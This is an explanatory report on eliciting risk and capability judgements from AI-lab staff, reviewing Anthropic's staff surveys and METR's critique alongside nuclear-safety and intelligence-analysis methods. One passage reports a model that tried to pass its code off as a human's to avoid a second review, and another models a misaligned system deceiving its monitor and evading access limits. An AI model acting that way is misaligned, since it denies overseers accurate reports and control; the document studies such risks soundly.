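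Alexander goes too far, though, when he concludes that people at AI companies are no more likely to raise the alarm than people outside them. Nobody has measured that properly. Outsiders also say 10%, but that doesn't show that shares have no effect on insiders, who might have said 5% or 20% without them. We also can't infer from Amodei's views in 2013 why he chooses to repeat them in a given week of 2026.

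Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, makes a more careful version of the charge that these replies don't refute. He argues that the danger may be real and the people describing it sincere, but their warnings can still help sell the product, whether or not they intend it. That may well be true, but it concerns the effect of a warning. Someone combining employees' estimates needs to know whether the employees believe them, and impressing investors doesn't make a 20% estimate less sincere.

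Private statements are more useful here than public ones. If the warnings were mainly marketing, staff should sound calmer when customers can't hear them. Coxon says they sound more afraid, and Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) describes months of conversations with dozens of people inside the companies, who sounded increasingly "spooked". People may speak differently to a reporter than to a friend, and neither account says how the people were chosen, but both suggest that staff understate their fears in public.

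Anonymity would not stop every exaggeration. An employee who thinks the risk is 20% but wants the government to act could answer 100%, knowing that the lab will publish the mean. In a survey of 100 people, she would raise the mean by 0.8 points, and ten like her would raise it by 8. Exaggerated answers would move a median much less.

### Which way the pressures lean

Pay and loyalty probably make lab employees too confident that their own company's safety work will succeed. The mortgage managers, the project teams at Google and the managers at NASA all had a stake in the outcome, and all expected a better one than they got. Some of the mortgage managers bought homes at the peak, which suggests that much of this overconfidence is sincere. Fear of being sued or of losing a job or shares mostly gives employees reason to say less in public than they believe.

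The argument that incentives lower overall p(doom) is weaker. Employees can also be too optimistic about how fast their research will advance, which raises their p(doom), and safety staff have their own reasons to see a larger danger. The three cases are also famous or available partly because the optimists turned out to be wrong, and none involved a product whose makers advertise how dangerous it might become. Adding five points to a lab's average of 10% to correct for employees' shares would therefore be a mistake.

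Once a lab's shares trade on a stock market, it could test whether owning them affects employees' estimates of risk. Each week, it could ask a different random group of employees for their p(doom) and compare the answers with recent changes in the share price. The comparison would be useful only in weeks when the whole market rose or fell for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a change in interest rates. If employees gave a lower p(doom) after their shares rose in those weeks, the lab could conclude that money was affecting their judgement and estimate roughly how much.

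## What happened when a lab used a staff survey to judge a danger threshold?

In February 2026 Anthropic judged how dangerous a new model was largely by surveying 16 of its employees. The survey covered the model's capabilities rather than the likelihood of a catastrophe, but it is probably the best-documented case of a lab relying on staff judgements in a safety decision. Anthropic published a breakdown of the answers and showed METR the questions, so outsiders can trace the headline result back to the employees' initial answers.

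### Why Anthropic asked its staff

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards the company needs once its models reach certain ability thresholds. One threshold at the time was the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic worried that a model this capable could speed up AI progress until the company's safety checks couldn't keep up. Once a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have to describe the main risks from models pursuing the wrong goals and explain how it had dealt with those risks.

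Anthropic used to rule out the threshold with automated tests, since a model that fails a task any junior researcher could do can't replace a junior researcher. Passing proves much less, because real research involves vague instructions and changing priorities, while a test needs a clear right answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model now passed most of these tests. In one, which involved making code run faster, Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold speed-up. The model achieved a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental set-up. Because the tests could no longer rule out the threshold, Anthropic based its decision mainly on the staff survey.

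Asking staff was reasonable because they had used the model for their own research and knew the job it might replace. Anthropic also tried to improve on its earlier surveys, which had focused on heavy users, by including people from general research channels and infrastructure roles. Heavy users may do work that is unusually easy to automate, but light users may not know what the model can do.

### From five to none

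The lab asked staff whether better tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model work through long tasks) could make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely and two thought the model could already do the job.

Anthropic then contacted those five people, but not the other eleven, because several of the five had given inconsistent answers, such as that the model could replace a researcher but probably couldn't handle a week-long task even with human help. According to Anthropic, each of the five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or, on reflection, thought the model was less capable. The company reported the result as 0 out of 16. In its Risk Report of the same month, Anthropic wrote that "none of the participants believed" the model met the threshold.

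That was not accurate. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) disclosed that one of the five had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". Even if so, we don't know how the person would have answered the right question. METR's original review, summarised in METR (2026), describes this as counting a missing answer as a negative one. METR dropped the complaint from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the wording.

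Following up with people who seem to have misread a question is good practice, but following up only with those who gave one of the answers biases the count. Suppose 30 of 100 employees really think a model meets the threshold, and one person in five misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. Six of the 30 say no and 14 of the other 70 say yes, so 38 people say yes in total. If the survey team follows up only with those 38, it corrects the 14 mistaken answers among them and reports 24, which is too low because six people who meant yes are still counted as no. If it follows up with all 100, it corrects those six as well and reports 30.

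METR worried that employees might feel more pressure to give reassuring answers in a direct conversation than in a survey. It rated this a minor issue and saw no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, although it had seen only summaries of the conversations. Anthropic also had less to gain from a "no" because it had already promised to write the report that crossing the threshold would require for every model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed it. It prepared one for Opus 4.6 regardless of the survey result.

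### What "unlikely" meant

METR thought the answer options were a bigger problem than the follow-up. The lowest option was "unlikely within 3 months", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. The result would have been 0 out of 16 whether all 16 employees had put the chance at 40% or at one in a thousand. Yet Anthropic used this result as its main support for the claim that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was "very low".

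The survey also made its purpose obvious. Its title was "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", and ASL-4 is Anthropic's name for a stricter tier of safeguards. Staff read at the start that their answers were a main input to ruling that tier in or out. The key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought it plausible that this wording nudged people towards understating what the model could do. Employees who felt some loyalty to the company, or wanted the model to ship, would have known that a low estimate of its abilities would help.

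METR listed the sample size as another minor issue. Sixteen people is too few to establish that hardly anyone at the company disagrees. If 17% of technical staff thought the model met the threshold, a random sample of 16 would miss all of them about 5% of the time, and Anthropic didn't describe its sample as random. But giving 300 people the same options would only have shown more precisely how many were below 50%.

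Even perfect survey answers could have missed a dramatic speedup in AI progress, because the threshold covered only the full automation of researchers' jobs. METR pointed out that AI could do all the engineering, run all the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of the research.

METR made several recommendations for future surveys:

- Add an option such as "very unlikely", meaning a chance below 1%, or let people enter any percentage.
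- Use neutral wording.
- Survey more people, and report what access each had to the model and for how long.
- Track other signs of faster progress too, such as improvements in the efficiency of algorithms and spending on AI research.

METR ultimately agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It based this on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the original Risk Report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review, which limited METR's independence, but it allowed a fairly damaging assessment to appear and redacted nothing.

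### The next model and a new threshold

Two months later, Anthropic asked a similar question about its next big model, Claude Mythos Preview. The *System Card* (2026) reports that one of 18 participants thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that a clarifying discussion with participants would lower these numbers, as it had last time, but didn't hold one.

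| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 16 | 18 |
| Thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher | 2 | 1 |
| Thought it might within three months | 3 | 4 |
| Total before any follow-up | 5 (31%) | 5 (28%) |
| Total after follow-up | 0, with one person not directly answering | No follow-up |

In their first answers, staff were no more impressed by Mythos Preview than by Opus 4.6, even though Anthropic describes the new model as a striking leap. The samples may have been too small to show the difference, or employees may have expected more of a "replacement" once they had better tools. The published figures, 0 out of 16 for Opus 4.6 and 5 out of 18 for Mythos Preview, suggest a large increase, but the follow-up affected the reported result more than the new model did.

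Publishing the unrevised answers was an improvement, since readers could judge them for themselves. The prediction that the answers would fall is less reassuring, because a survey team that knows which way answers should move before it talks to anyone will find it hard to run a neutral conversation.

By this time the survey no longer matched the formal threshold. To cross it under the revised policy, a model had to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or speed up AI progress dramatically, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic concluded, with less confidence than for any earlier model, that Mythos Preview could do neither. It relied mainly on a qualitative judgement by its Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked to employees and watched how research was going. The company conceded that it was "inherently difficult to make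 its basis legible". Employees' views still counted, but one person combined them in his or her head, which outsiders can check even less easily than a survey of 18 people.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) puts the model well below the company's human engineers. Its evidence on AI research includes benchmark trends, internal measures of acceleration, external testing and examples of bad work. In one example, the model tried to pass its code off as a human's to avoid a second review.

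In August Anthropic published another Risk Report, which the blogger thezvi (2026) reviewed in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic's report introduced CoBench, which tests whether a model can find the root causes of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. The test leaves out problems that Mythos Preview handled reliably. Mythos Preview scored 54.8% and an unreleased system called Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%.

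A test like this avoids many of the survey's faults, because a model's score doesn't depend on what employees would like to be true. But somebody still has to choose the pass mark, here 85%. For one of the older test suites, Anthropic based the cut-off on the judgement of the suite's designer. Opus 4.6 scored 0.61 against a cut-off of 0.6, so it would have failed if the designer had chosen a slightly higher one.

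Anthropic still consults its staff. According to thezvi, substantial numbers of engineers now say that AI could entirely replace junior employees within several months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company thinks AI has made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) notes signs of acceleration. Some of the August report's judgements about fields outside AI come from very few people. The estimate that AI has made robotics research 10% faster came from a single interviewee.

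### How well do people judge AI's effect on their own work?

METR doubted the survey partly because it had seen people make large errors about something simpler. In early 2025 it ran a randomised trial with 16 software developers and compared their beliefs about how AI affected the time their tasks took with the measured effect. On average, the developers overestimated the benefit by 40 percentage points. An error that large could make a 20% slowdown feel like a 20% speed-up. The trial shows that skilled people can misjudge tasks they have only just finished, but it doesn't show how much AI helps developers now, because the tools of early 2025 are long out of date.

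METR (2026) followed this with a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. It asked about speed and value, which people easily confuse. Speed is how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, while value is how much more useful work a person produces with it. A researcher can use AI to build an interactive dashboard in a fraction of the usual time, but that adds little value if the project hardly needed one. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. The median gain in value was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question. Two of the questions produced different answers even though the answers should have been roughly equivalent.

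METR also looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public results from the work of only two of them, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains.

METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR weakly favours the explanation that they corrected for the bias it had found in other people, but they may also have overcorrected or done different work. If the first explanation is right, showing lab employees evidence of their past errors could improve their estimates. But METR staff may also have reported low gains because their colleagues expected them to.

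The survey has common sampling weaknesses. METR recruited many participants through GitHub, academic directories and its own contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed took part. It advises AI companies to carefully define the quantity they ask about, survey enough people, and question managers or productivity researchers, who might give less biased answers than people judging their own output.

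Anthropic's employees disagreed widely about their own productivity too. Their estimates of how much Opus 4.6 had increased it ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100% and a mean of 152%. If all 16 employees gave a figure, leaving out the 700% estimate would lower the mean to about 115%. The Decoder (2026) describes a later survey of 130 employees, in which the median estimate was that Mythos Preview had quadrupled output. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, and cited METR's research as a reason.

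This complicates the criticism of the Opus 4.6 survey. If people tend to exaggerate how much AI helps them, they may also exaggerate how close it is to replacing a colleague, which would make a danger threshold look nearer than it is. The survey's title and wording pushed answers the other way. Nobody knows which effect was larger, so we can't tell whether 5 out of 16 was too high or too low.

### From capabilities to catastrophe

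A survey about catastrophic risk could easily repeat the mistake with the answer options, and it would do more harm there because most p(doom) estimates are well below 50%. If "below 50%" were the lowest option, an employee who puts the risk of extinction at 15% would give the same answer as one who puts it at zero, and the lab could report that hardly any of its staff expect a catastrophe. Even a lowest option of "below 5%" would hide the difference between 4% and one in a million.

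A lab might also be tempted to check whether an employee who answers 60% understood the question, but not one who answers 0.1%, because the lower answer looks normal. It would be better to ask everyone the same clarifying questions, or a random sample if that takes too long, and to publish the answers from before and after the follow-up. The results should count people who don't answer as non-respondents.

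Clarification is harder when the subject is catastrophe. If someone thinks that "entry-level researcher" means an intern, the survey team can show her the job description. The team can similarly correct misunderstandings of p(doom) questions, such as an overlooked time limit. But if an employee lowers her estimate from 30% to 10% after discussing it with someone from the company, the team has no comparable document to show which figure is better. She may have thought harder about the question or sensed which answer the company preferred.

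The greatest difference is the other evidence available. METR could set the weak survey aside and still reach a conclusion, because it had tested the model and could see what happened when the public used it. Nobody can run an experiment on human extinction, and the absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence about systems that don't exist yet. Employees also work with AI every day, but they have never experienced the event that p(doom) describes. We therefore have less reason to trust their estimates of catastrophe than their estimates of their own productivity, which were already poor.

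Developers overrated their AI tools in 2025, but that doesn't show that lab employees overestimate p(doom), since optimism about AI can lower p(doom) as well as raise it. So it would be a mistake to divide a lab's average p(doom) by some factor on that basis.

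## How does nuclear safety obtain probabilities from experts?

US nuclear regulators began estimating the chance of a meltdown before any reactor of the kind they were studying had suffered one. Reviewers faulted their early attempts for relying on in-house experts and understating uncertainty. The regulators responded by changing how they choose experts, question them and combine their answers.

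### The first estimate and its critics

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors in the United States. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), better known as WASH-1400, estimated the chance that a reactor's core would melt at about 1 in 20,000 per year. The study took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. The team couldn't get this estimate by counting past accidents, because reactors of this type had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melting.

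Instead, the team split the accident into steps. An event tree starts with a failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and follows what happens if each safety system works or fails. A fault tree starts with the failure of one of those systems and works back to possible causes, such as a stuck valve or an operator's mistake. In a simplified example, if a pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years and the emergency cooling then fails one time in 20, this sequence melts the core once in 20,000 reactor-years. Some probabilities came from equipment records and others from engineers' judgement.

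In 1977 the NRC appointed a group under H. W. Lewis to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the method but couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. They were sure, however, that the study greatly understated its uncertainty. The study had given a margin of error of a factor of five in either direction, or a range from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 100,000.

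Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the study's procedure for estimating control rod failures "boggles the mind". Control rods shut a reactor down, and the study needed the chance that three neighbouring rods would all fail. One rod failed about once in 10,000 tries. If the failures were independent, all three would fail once in a trillion tries. If one failure in a hundred had a cause that disabled all the rods, they would all fail once in a million tries. The study took the square root of the product of these two figures and got one in a billion. An ordinary average would have given about one in two million, which is 500 times higher.

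Even people who thought the study overstated the risk agreed that it understated the uncertainty. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* concluded that the study had probably overstated the average risk by a factor of 12 and had made its error bars too small by a factor of 13. In a statement quoted by the anti-nuclear group WISE International, the NRC announced that it no longer considered the estimate of overall risk reliable.

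Six months after the Lewis report, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. One accident couldn't prove the estimate wrong. Lewis and colleagues had cited 659 reactor-years for similar reactors in the US and abroad. Over that many reactor-years, a risk of 1 in 20,000 per year for each reactor implies about a 3% chance of at least one melted core, and a risk of 1 in 4,000 implies about 15%.

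The Lewis group did not object to the use of opinions as such, noting that racetrack betting odds are subjective but match the results remarkably well over time. The group was also reassured that engineers had judged single steps, many involving familiar kinds of events, and that nobody had guessed the overall chance of a core melt. It expected very large errors only where there was no experience at all. A lab employee who gives a p(doom) judges the whole chain of events at once, which the reactor engineers avoided, and nobody has experience of how that chain ends.

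### NUREG-1150 step by step

The NRC's next major study, NRC's *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), covered five power plants and usually goes by its report number, NUREG-1150. Its first round of judgements came mainly from in-house experts and project staff, and peer reviewers strongly criticised it, according to *Eliciting probabilities from experts in complex technical problems*. The project started again with about 40 experts from universities, consulting firms and national laboratories, who supplied roughly 1,000 probability distributions. Reviewers liked the second attempt much better. It went as follows:

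1. Staff picked questions that mattered a lot to the overall risk, were very uncertain and had no widely accepted data. One was whether molten fuel would burn through the steel shell around the reactor at the Peach Bottom plant.
2. They set up seven panels of three to ten people with recognised expertise, such as a record of publications on the subject. They drew members from the nuclear industry, the NRC and its contractors, and universities.
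3. Specialists taught the experts how to express what they knew as probabilities and warned them about overconfidence. The experts practised on almanac questions with known answers.
4. Staff presented the evidence and suggested ways to break each question into parts. Outside researchers and plant representatives gave their views too, often over several days. The panel could add or drop questions.
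5. The experts then had between one and four months to do their own analysis, run calculations and look for more evidence.
6. Each panel met again to discuss its members' methods, but not their probabilities, to prevent conformity.
7. Each expert gave probabilities and reasons in a private interview, usually with one person trained in elicitation and one who knew the subject.
8. Staff averaged the answers with equal weights. Every expert checked the write-up of his or her own judgement.

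The sixth step keeps the Delphi method's exchange of reasons but leaves out the numbers. In the last step, staff went back to every expert, which avoids a fault in Anthropic's survey, where only people who had given one kind of answer received a follow-up.

Breaking the question into parts makes disagreements easier to understand. Suppose two experts agree there is a 60% chance that molten fuel reaches the steel shell. One thinks the fuel would then have a 50% chance of burning through, and the other thinks 10%. Their overall probabilities of a burn-through are therefore 30% and 6%. Since they disagree only about the second part, they know that an experiment on hot metal would be more useful than further debate about where the fuel flows.

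The NRC weighted experts equally because many earlier studies had found that equal weights performed best. This also spared staff from ranking eminent people. However, on a panel of three, one unusual answer can dominate the combined result.

NUREG-1150 also addressed the complaint about error bars by using a computer to repeatedly draw values from the experts' distributions and recalculate the risk each time. This produced a range of results instead of a single figure, and the range was wider where experts disagreed. A lab that reports only its employees' average p(doom) leaves out how much they disagree.

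### Two earthquake studies that disagreed

Reactor designers need to know how often strong earthquakes will shake a site, but the eastern United States has too few earthquake records to determine this. In the late 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the power industry, each combined experts' judgements for the region east of the Rocky Mountains. For most sites, their mean estimates differed significantly, but their medians were much closer.

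As in the AI Impacts survey, a few extreme answers can pull the mean far above the median. Suppose four experts put the annual chance of damaging shaking at 1 in 10,000 and a fifth puts it at 1 in 100. The median is 1 in 10,000, but the mean is about 1 in 480. Another study whose fifth expert gave a much lower probability would have nearly the same median but a far lower mean, even if its experts understood earthquakes equally well.

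The NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to work out a better procedure. Robert Budnitz, who had also served on the Lewis group, chaired it. *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis et al., 1997) concluded that such studies reach different results mainly because of their procedures, rather than technical differences. This conclusion rests on the judgement of experienced people, who didn't search the two studies forensically for errors and acknowledged that the inputs had also differed. It also suited sponsors who had backed rival studies, since it didn't require either side's geologists to be wrong.

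According to Budnitz and colleagues, confusion about each expert's role was a common source of trouble. A proponent argues for a particular theory, an evaluator judges how well the evidence supports each theory, and an integrator combines these judgements into one distribution. A geologist who has spent twenty years defending her own model of a fault can be an excellent proponent, but as an evaluator she has to assess her rivals' models fairly. The same person can do both jobs if everyone knows which one she is doing at the time.

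SSHAC wanted the final distribution to show the range of interpretations that the informed technical community could support, weighted by credibility, rather than a consensus. In its most elaborate procedure, experts first evaluate the competing views, then advise on how to represent the community as a whole. Someone who believes one theory can therefore still give substantial weight to another. This makes the result depend less on who is on the panel, but the whole community could still be wrong, as England's physicians were about cholera.

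The committee set out four levels of study for questions of increasing difficulty.

| Level | How experts take part |
|---|---|
| 1 | A small team reviews published data and models and makes the estimate |
| 2 | The team also consults outside experts, including proponents of rival models |
| 3 | The team brings those experts together in workshops to present and defend their views |
| 4 | A panel of evaluators gives separate judgements, and a facilitator helps them interact and combines the results |

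Most recent large studies have used Level 3. The NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018) describes three workshops for a Level 3 study. In the first, participants identify the important questions and the available data. In the second, proponents debate their models. In the third, the team presents a preliminary model and learns how its choices affect the result. The NRC contrasts this with traditional elicitation, which assumes that experts arrive knowing their answers.

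Every level requires participatory peer review, in which independent reviewers follow the work from the start. At the end, they must write a letter on whether the team considered the relevant evidence and justified its choices. METR reviewed Anthropic's staff survey only after people had answered it. A reviewer involved from the start could have objected to the vague "unlikely" option in time for Anthropic to change it.

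The SSHAC process gives the integrators a lot of power. The sponsors of the 1997 report welcomed the chance to reduce an outlier's weight, because under equal weighting a single extreme expert could strongly affect the result. Under the 2018 guidelines, teams should leave out interpretations they consider indefensible instead of giving them a small weight. This is sensible when a theory conflicts with good data, but a team at an AI lab could use the same rule to remove a scenario that worries a minority of its colleagues, who might have read an incident report that the others haven't. The NRC concedes that no quantitative test can show whether a study has captured the right range, so reviewers have to judge this themselves.

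### Testing the experts

Roger Cooke's classical model, published in 1991, weights experts by how well they answer questions with checkable answers. Experts answer these calibration questions, which come from their own field, alongside the questions of real interest (Colson and Cooke 2018, *Expert Elicitation*). The experts don't know the true answers, but the organiser does or soon will. *Progress with Out of Sample Validation* (Cooke and Colson 2015) suggests using about ten calibration questions, which researchers also call seed questions.

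For each question, an expert gives three numbers. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the true value is below the lowest, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one and a 95% chance that it is below the highest. These numbers create four bands, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. If pᵢ stands for these expected shares and sᵢ for the shares actually found over N seed questions, her mismatch is:

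D = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

An empty band adds zero to the mismatch. The calibration score, C, is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by chance. Cooke calculates it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is standard for this kind of comparison. The score runs from 0 to 1, with higher scores indicating better calibration.

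An expert could be well calibrated but useless if all her ranges were enormous. The information score, I, therefore rewards narrow ranges. If rᵢ is the share of the plausible range that falls in each band, the score for one question is:

I = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ)

The organiser averages this over the questions to get I, then gives each expert a weight proportional to C × I, or no weight if the expert's calibration falls below a chosen cut-off. Over a long run of seed questions, experts maximise their expected weight by stating what they really believe, so the method works like a proper scoring rule.

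Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions, each with a plausible range from 0 to 100. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume each expert gives the same three numbers for every question.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| The three numbers given | 25, 50, 75 | 40, 50, 60 |
| True values in the four bands | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2, 3, 3, 2 |
| Mismatch, D | 0.89 | 6.22 |
| Calibration, C | 0.83 | 0.10 |
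| Information, I | 0.37 | 1.15 |
| C × I | 0.305 | 0.116 |
| Weight | 72% | 28% |

Expert B's ranges are more informative, but four of the ten true values fall outside them, when only one should. If A then gives some accident a 20% chance and B gives it 5%, the weighted average is about 16%, compared with 12.5% under equal weights. If six true values had fallen outside B's ranges, three on each side, B's calibration score would have dropped to about 0.002 and B's weight to less than 1%. Experts therefore can't gain much by sounding more certain than they are.

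Performance weights did better than equal weights in 32 of 33 professional studies carried out between 2006 and 2015. But that comparison used the same seed questions to set the weights and to judge them, which favours performance weighting. Cross-validation is fairer because it sets the weights on some seed questions and tests them on the rest. When researchers used 80% of the questions to set the weights, performance weighting still scored higher on calibration multiplied by information in 26 of the 33 studies.

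It outperformed equal weights by giving narrower ranges, but its calibration score on the held-back questions was only about 75% of theirs. A user who mainly wants to avoid false confidence could reasonably choose equal weights from the same data.

Other tests have been less favourable to performance weights. Lin and Cheng (2009) removed one seed question at a time in 40 studies and found no significant difference between the two methods. Supporters of performance weights reply that this test is unfair. If an expert did badly on one question, leaving it out raises her weight in the combined answer to that question.

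Ten questions are also very few. The calibration scores of perfectly calibrated experts are spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, so about one in ten of them would score as badly as Expert B by chance alone. More seed questions would help, but each one takes time that experts could spend on the real problem.

### What an AI lab could copy

A lab could adopt most of the NUREG-1150 procedure now. It could train its employees, give them time to prepare, have them discuss their reasons without sharing numbers, and interview them privately. This would take far longer than a questionnaire, and the lab might release another model before its experts had finished preparing. But 30 employees who each spent a month on the question would probably tell us more than 1,000 who each spent a minute on it.

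Good seed questions would be easy to find too. A lab could ask how many of last month's security alerts were real, or how an unreleased model scored on a private test, since it has the answers and many of its employees don't. The responses would show who recognises the limits of their knowledge about current systems, but not who is right about extinction. The weights could also shift the average for the wrong reason. If safety staff did best because they read security alerts all day, and they also had higher p(doom)s, the lab's average would rise.

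Nuclear experts, too, often have financial ties to their industry, since many people who understand reactors have worked on them. Regulators have mostly tried to balance and disclose these ties rather than ban them. The Lewis group included past critics and defenders of the Reactor Safety Study, as well as people with no earlier involvement. SSHAC's members included a manager at the utility Pacific Gas & Electric. For decisions about radioactive waste, the NRC asks for experts who are willing to declare possible conflicts of interest and make their names public alongside their judgements.

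A balanced panel can still give a biased average. If half its members understate a risk by ten percentage points and the other half are unbiased, the average is five points too low. Outsiders also need to know enough to challenge the insiders. University scientists can study molten metal and earthquakes for themselves, but they can't study an unreleased AI model unless its developer gives them access, as four companies did for METR. A lab that asks only its own staff is choosing experts roughly as NUREG-1150 did before reviewers sent it back.

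The fault tree is the hardest part to copy for AI. Reactor analysts have failure records for pumps and valves, and they broadly agree on how a core can melt. Nobody has comparable records for the steps that might lead from a misbehaving AI system to human extinction, and researchers disagree about what those steps are. Even for reactors, Lewis and colleagues doubted the study's claim that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human error added almost nothing to the risk. They thought nobody could prove that a fault tree was complete.

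The control-rod problem would also arise here. Suppose a dangerous model has to get past three safeguards: its training, a monitor and limits on its access to other computers. If employees give each safeguard a 10% chance of failing and treat the failures as independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.1%. But a model whose training has failed may also be good at deceiving the monitor and getting around the limits. If there is a 30% chance that the other two safeguards fail when the training does, the chance that all three fail is 3%, which is 30 times as high. Employees would need to estimate that 30% directly, and they have hardly any experience to base it on.

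When there is too little data, Lewis and colleagues recommended using the trees to map how an accident could unfold, stating the limits of knowledge and giving upper and lower bounds where possible, without pressure to quantify the rest. A lab could similarly publish its employees' ranges for each step, including steps for which most employees refused to give one.

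## How does intelligence analysis protect judgements from pressure and groupthink?

Intelligence analysts often write for leaders who already prefer one answer, whereas nuclear experts usually advise a regulator that wants to know how dangerous a reactor is. Analysts also work from secret information, so few outsiders can correct them, and their managers decide what goes into the final report. Employees who judge the dangers of their own lab's models are in a similar position. US intelligence agencies have rules meant to keep analysts' judgements clear and independent, and public inquiries have examined in detail how those judgements failed over Iraq.

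### What "a serious possibility" meant

In March 1951, a National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' most authoritative kind of joint report, called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent sat on the board that had agreed on this wording. A few days later, as Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability*, a senior State Department official asked him what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65%. The official was startled, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

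Kent then asked the other board members how likely they had thought the attack was, and their figures ranged from about 20% to about 80%. They had worked on the text together without noticing that they disagreed.

Kent and a colleague drew up a chart that assigned odds to five phrases. "Probable", for example, meant 75%, give or take about 12 points. Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", objected that this gave language a bogus precision, and he gave up on making the chart official. Wark's survey in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found that people broadly agreed on what "probable" meant but disagreed a lot about many other phrases.

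The agencies now have an official scale. It appears in ICD 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

This scale would work badly for p(doom). An employee who puts the risk of extinction at 10% would have to call it "very unlikely", which sounds like a reason to stop worrying. On Kent's chart, the same 10% would have been "almost certainly not". An employee who puts the risk at one in a million would have no phrase to use, because the scale stops at 1%. Kent himself saw that a 30% chance of something important matters a great deal, but that readers who see "improbable" may dismiss it. A lab should therefore collect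 and publish these estimates as numbers.

ICD 203 also separates the likelihood of an event from an analyst's confidence in the judgement, which depends on how good the evidence and reasoning are. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers might confuse them. For example, an analyst could give a 50% chance both to a coin landing heads and to a coup in a country they know little about, with high confidence in the first estimate and hardly any in the second.

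The distinction would help with employees who, according to Axios, use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty. But people would interpret labels such as "low confidence" differently, as they did "serious possibility". It would be better to ask each employee how far her estimate might move if she spent a month studying the question. Of two employees who both say 10%, one might answer between 8% and 12%, and the other between 1% and 40%.

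Kent also described how hard it was to refuse a request for an estimate. If analysts said that nobody could know the answer, officials asked what they were being paid for. His office once had to produce tables showing how a country might divide a stockpile it didn't yet have among weapons that didn't yet exist. The office printed a caution across the tables in red in case they became separated from the written warnings, a safeguard that a p(doom) quoted in a headline lacks.

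### The estimate on Iraq

In October 2002, five months before the invasion of Iraq, the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. It put the chemical stockpile at 100 to 500 metric tons. Most agencies also believed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the invasion, investigators found no biological stockpiles, no substantial chemical ones and no evidence of an attempt to rebuild the nuclear programme after 1991.

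The nuclear judgement relied heavily on Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA thought the tubes were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium, but the State Department's intelligence bureau thought they were probably for artillery rockets. The bureau cited the large quantities, how the Iraqis had tested the tubes and their unusual lack of secrecy in buying them. It also drew on technical experts at the Department of Energy, who considered the tubes a poor fit for centrifuges. The bureau concluded that the evidence didn't "add up to a compelling case" that Iraq was pursuing a full nuclear weapons programme.

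The Department of Energy nevertheless sided with the majority on the main question, because it thought Iraq's other activities were enough to show the programme was under way. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) said they would not have reached that conclusion without the tubes.

| Agency | Were the tubes for centrifuges? | Was the other evidence enough without them? | Was Iraq rebuilding the programme? |
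|---|---|---|---|
| CIA | Yes | No | Yes |
| DIA | Yes | No | Yes |
| Energy | No | Yes | Yes |
| State | No | No | Not shown |

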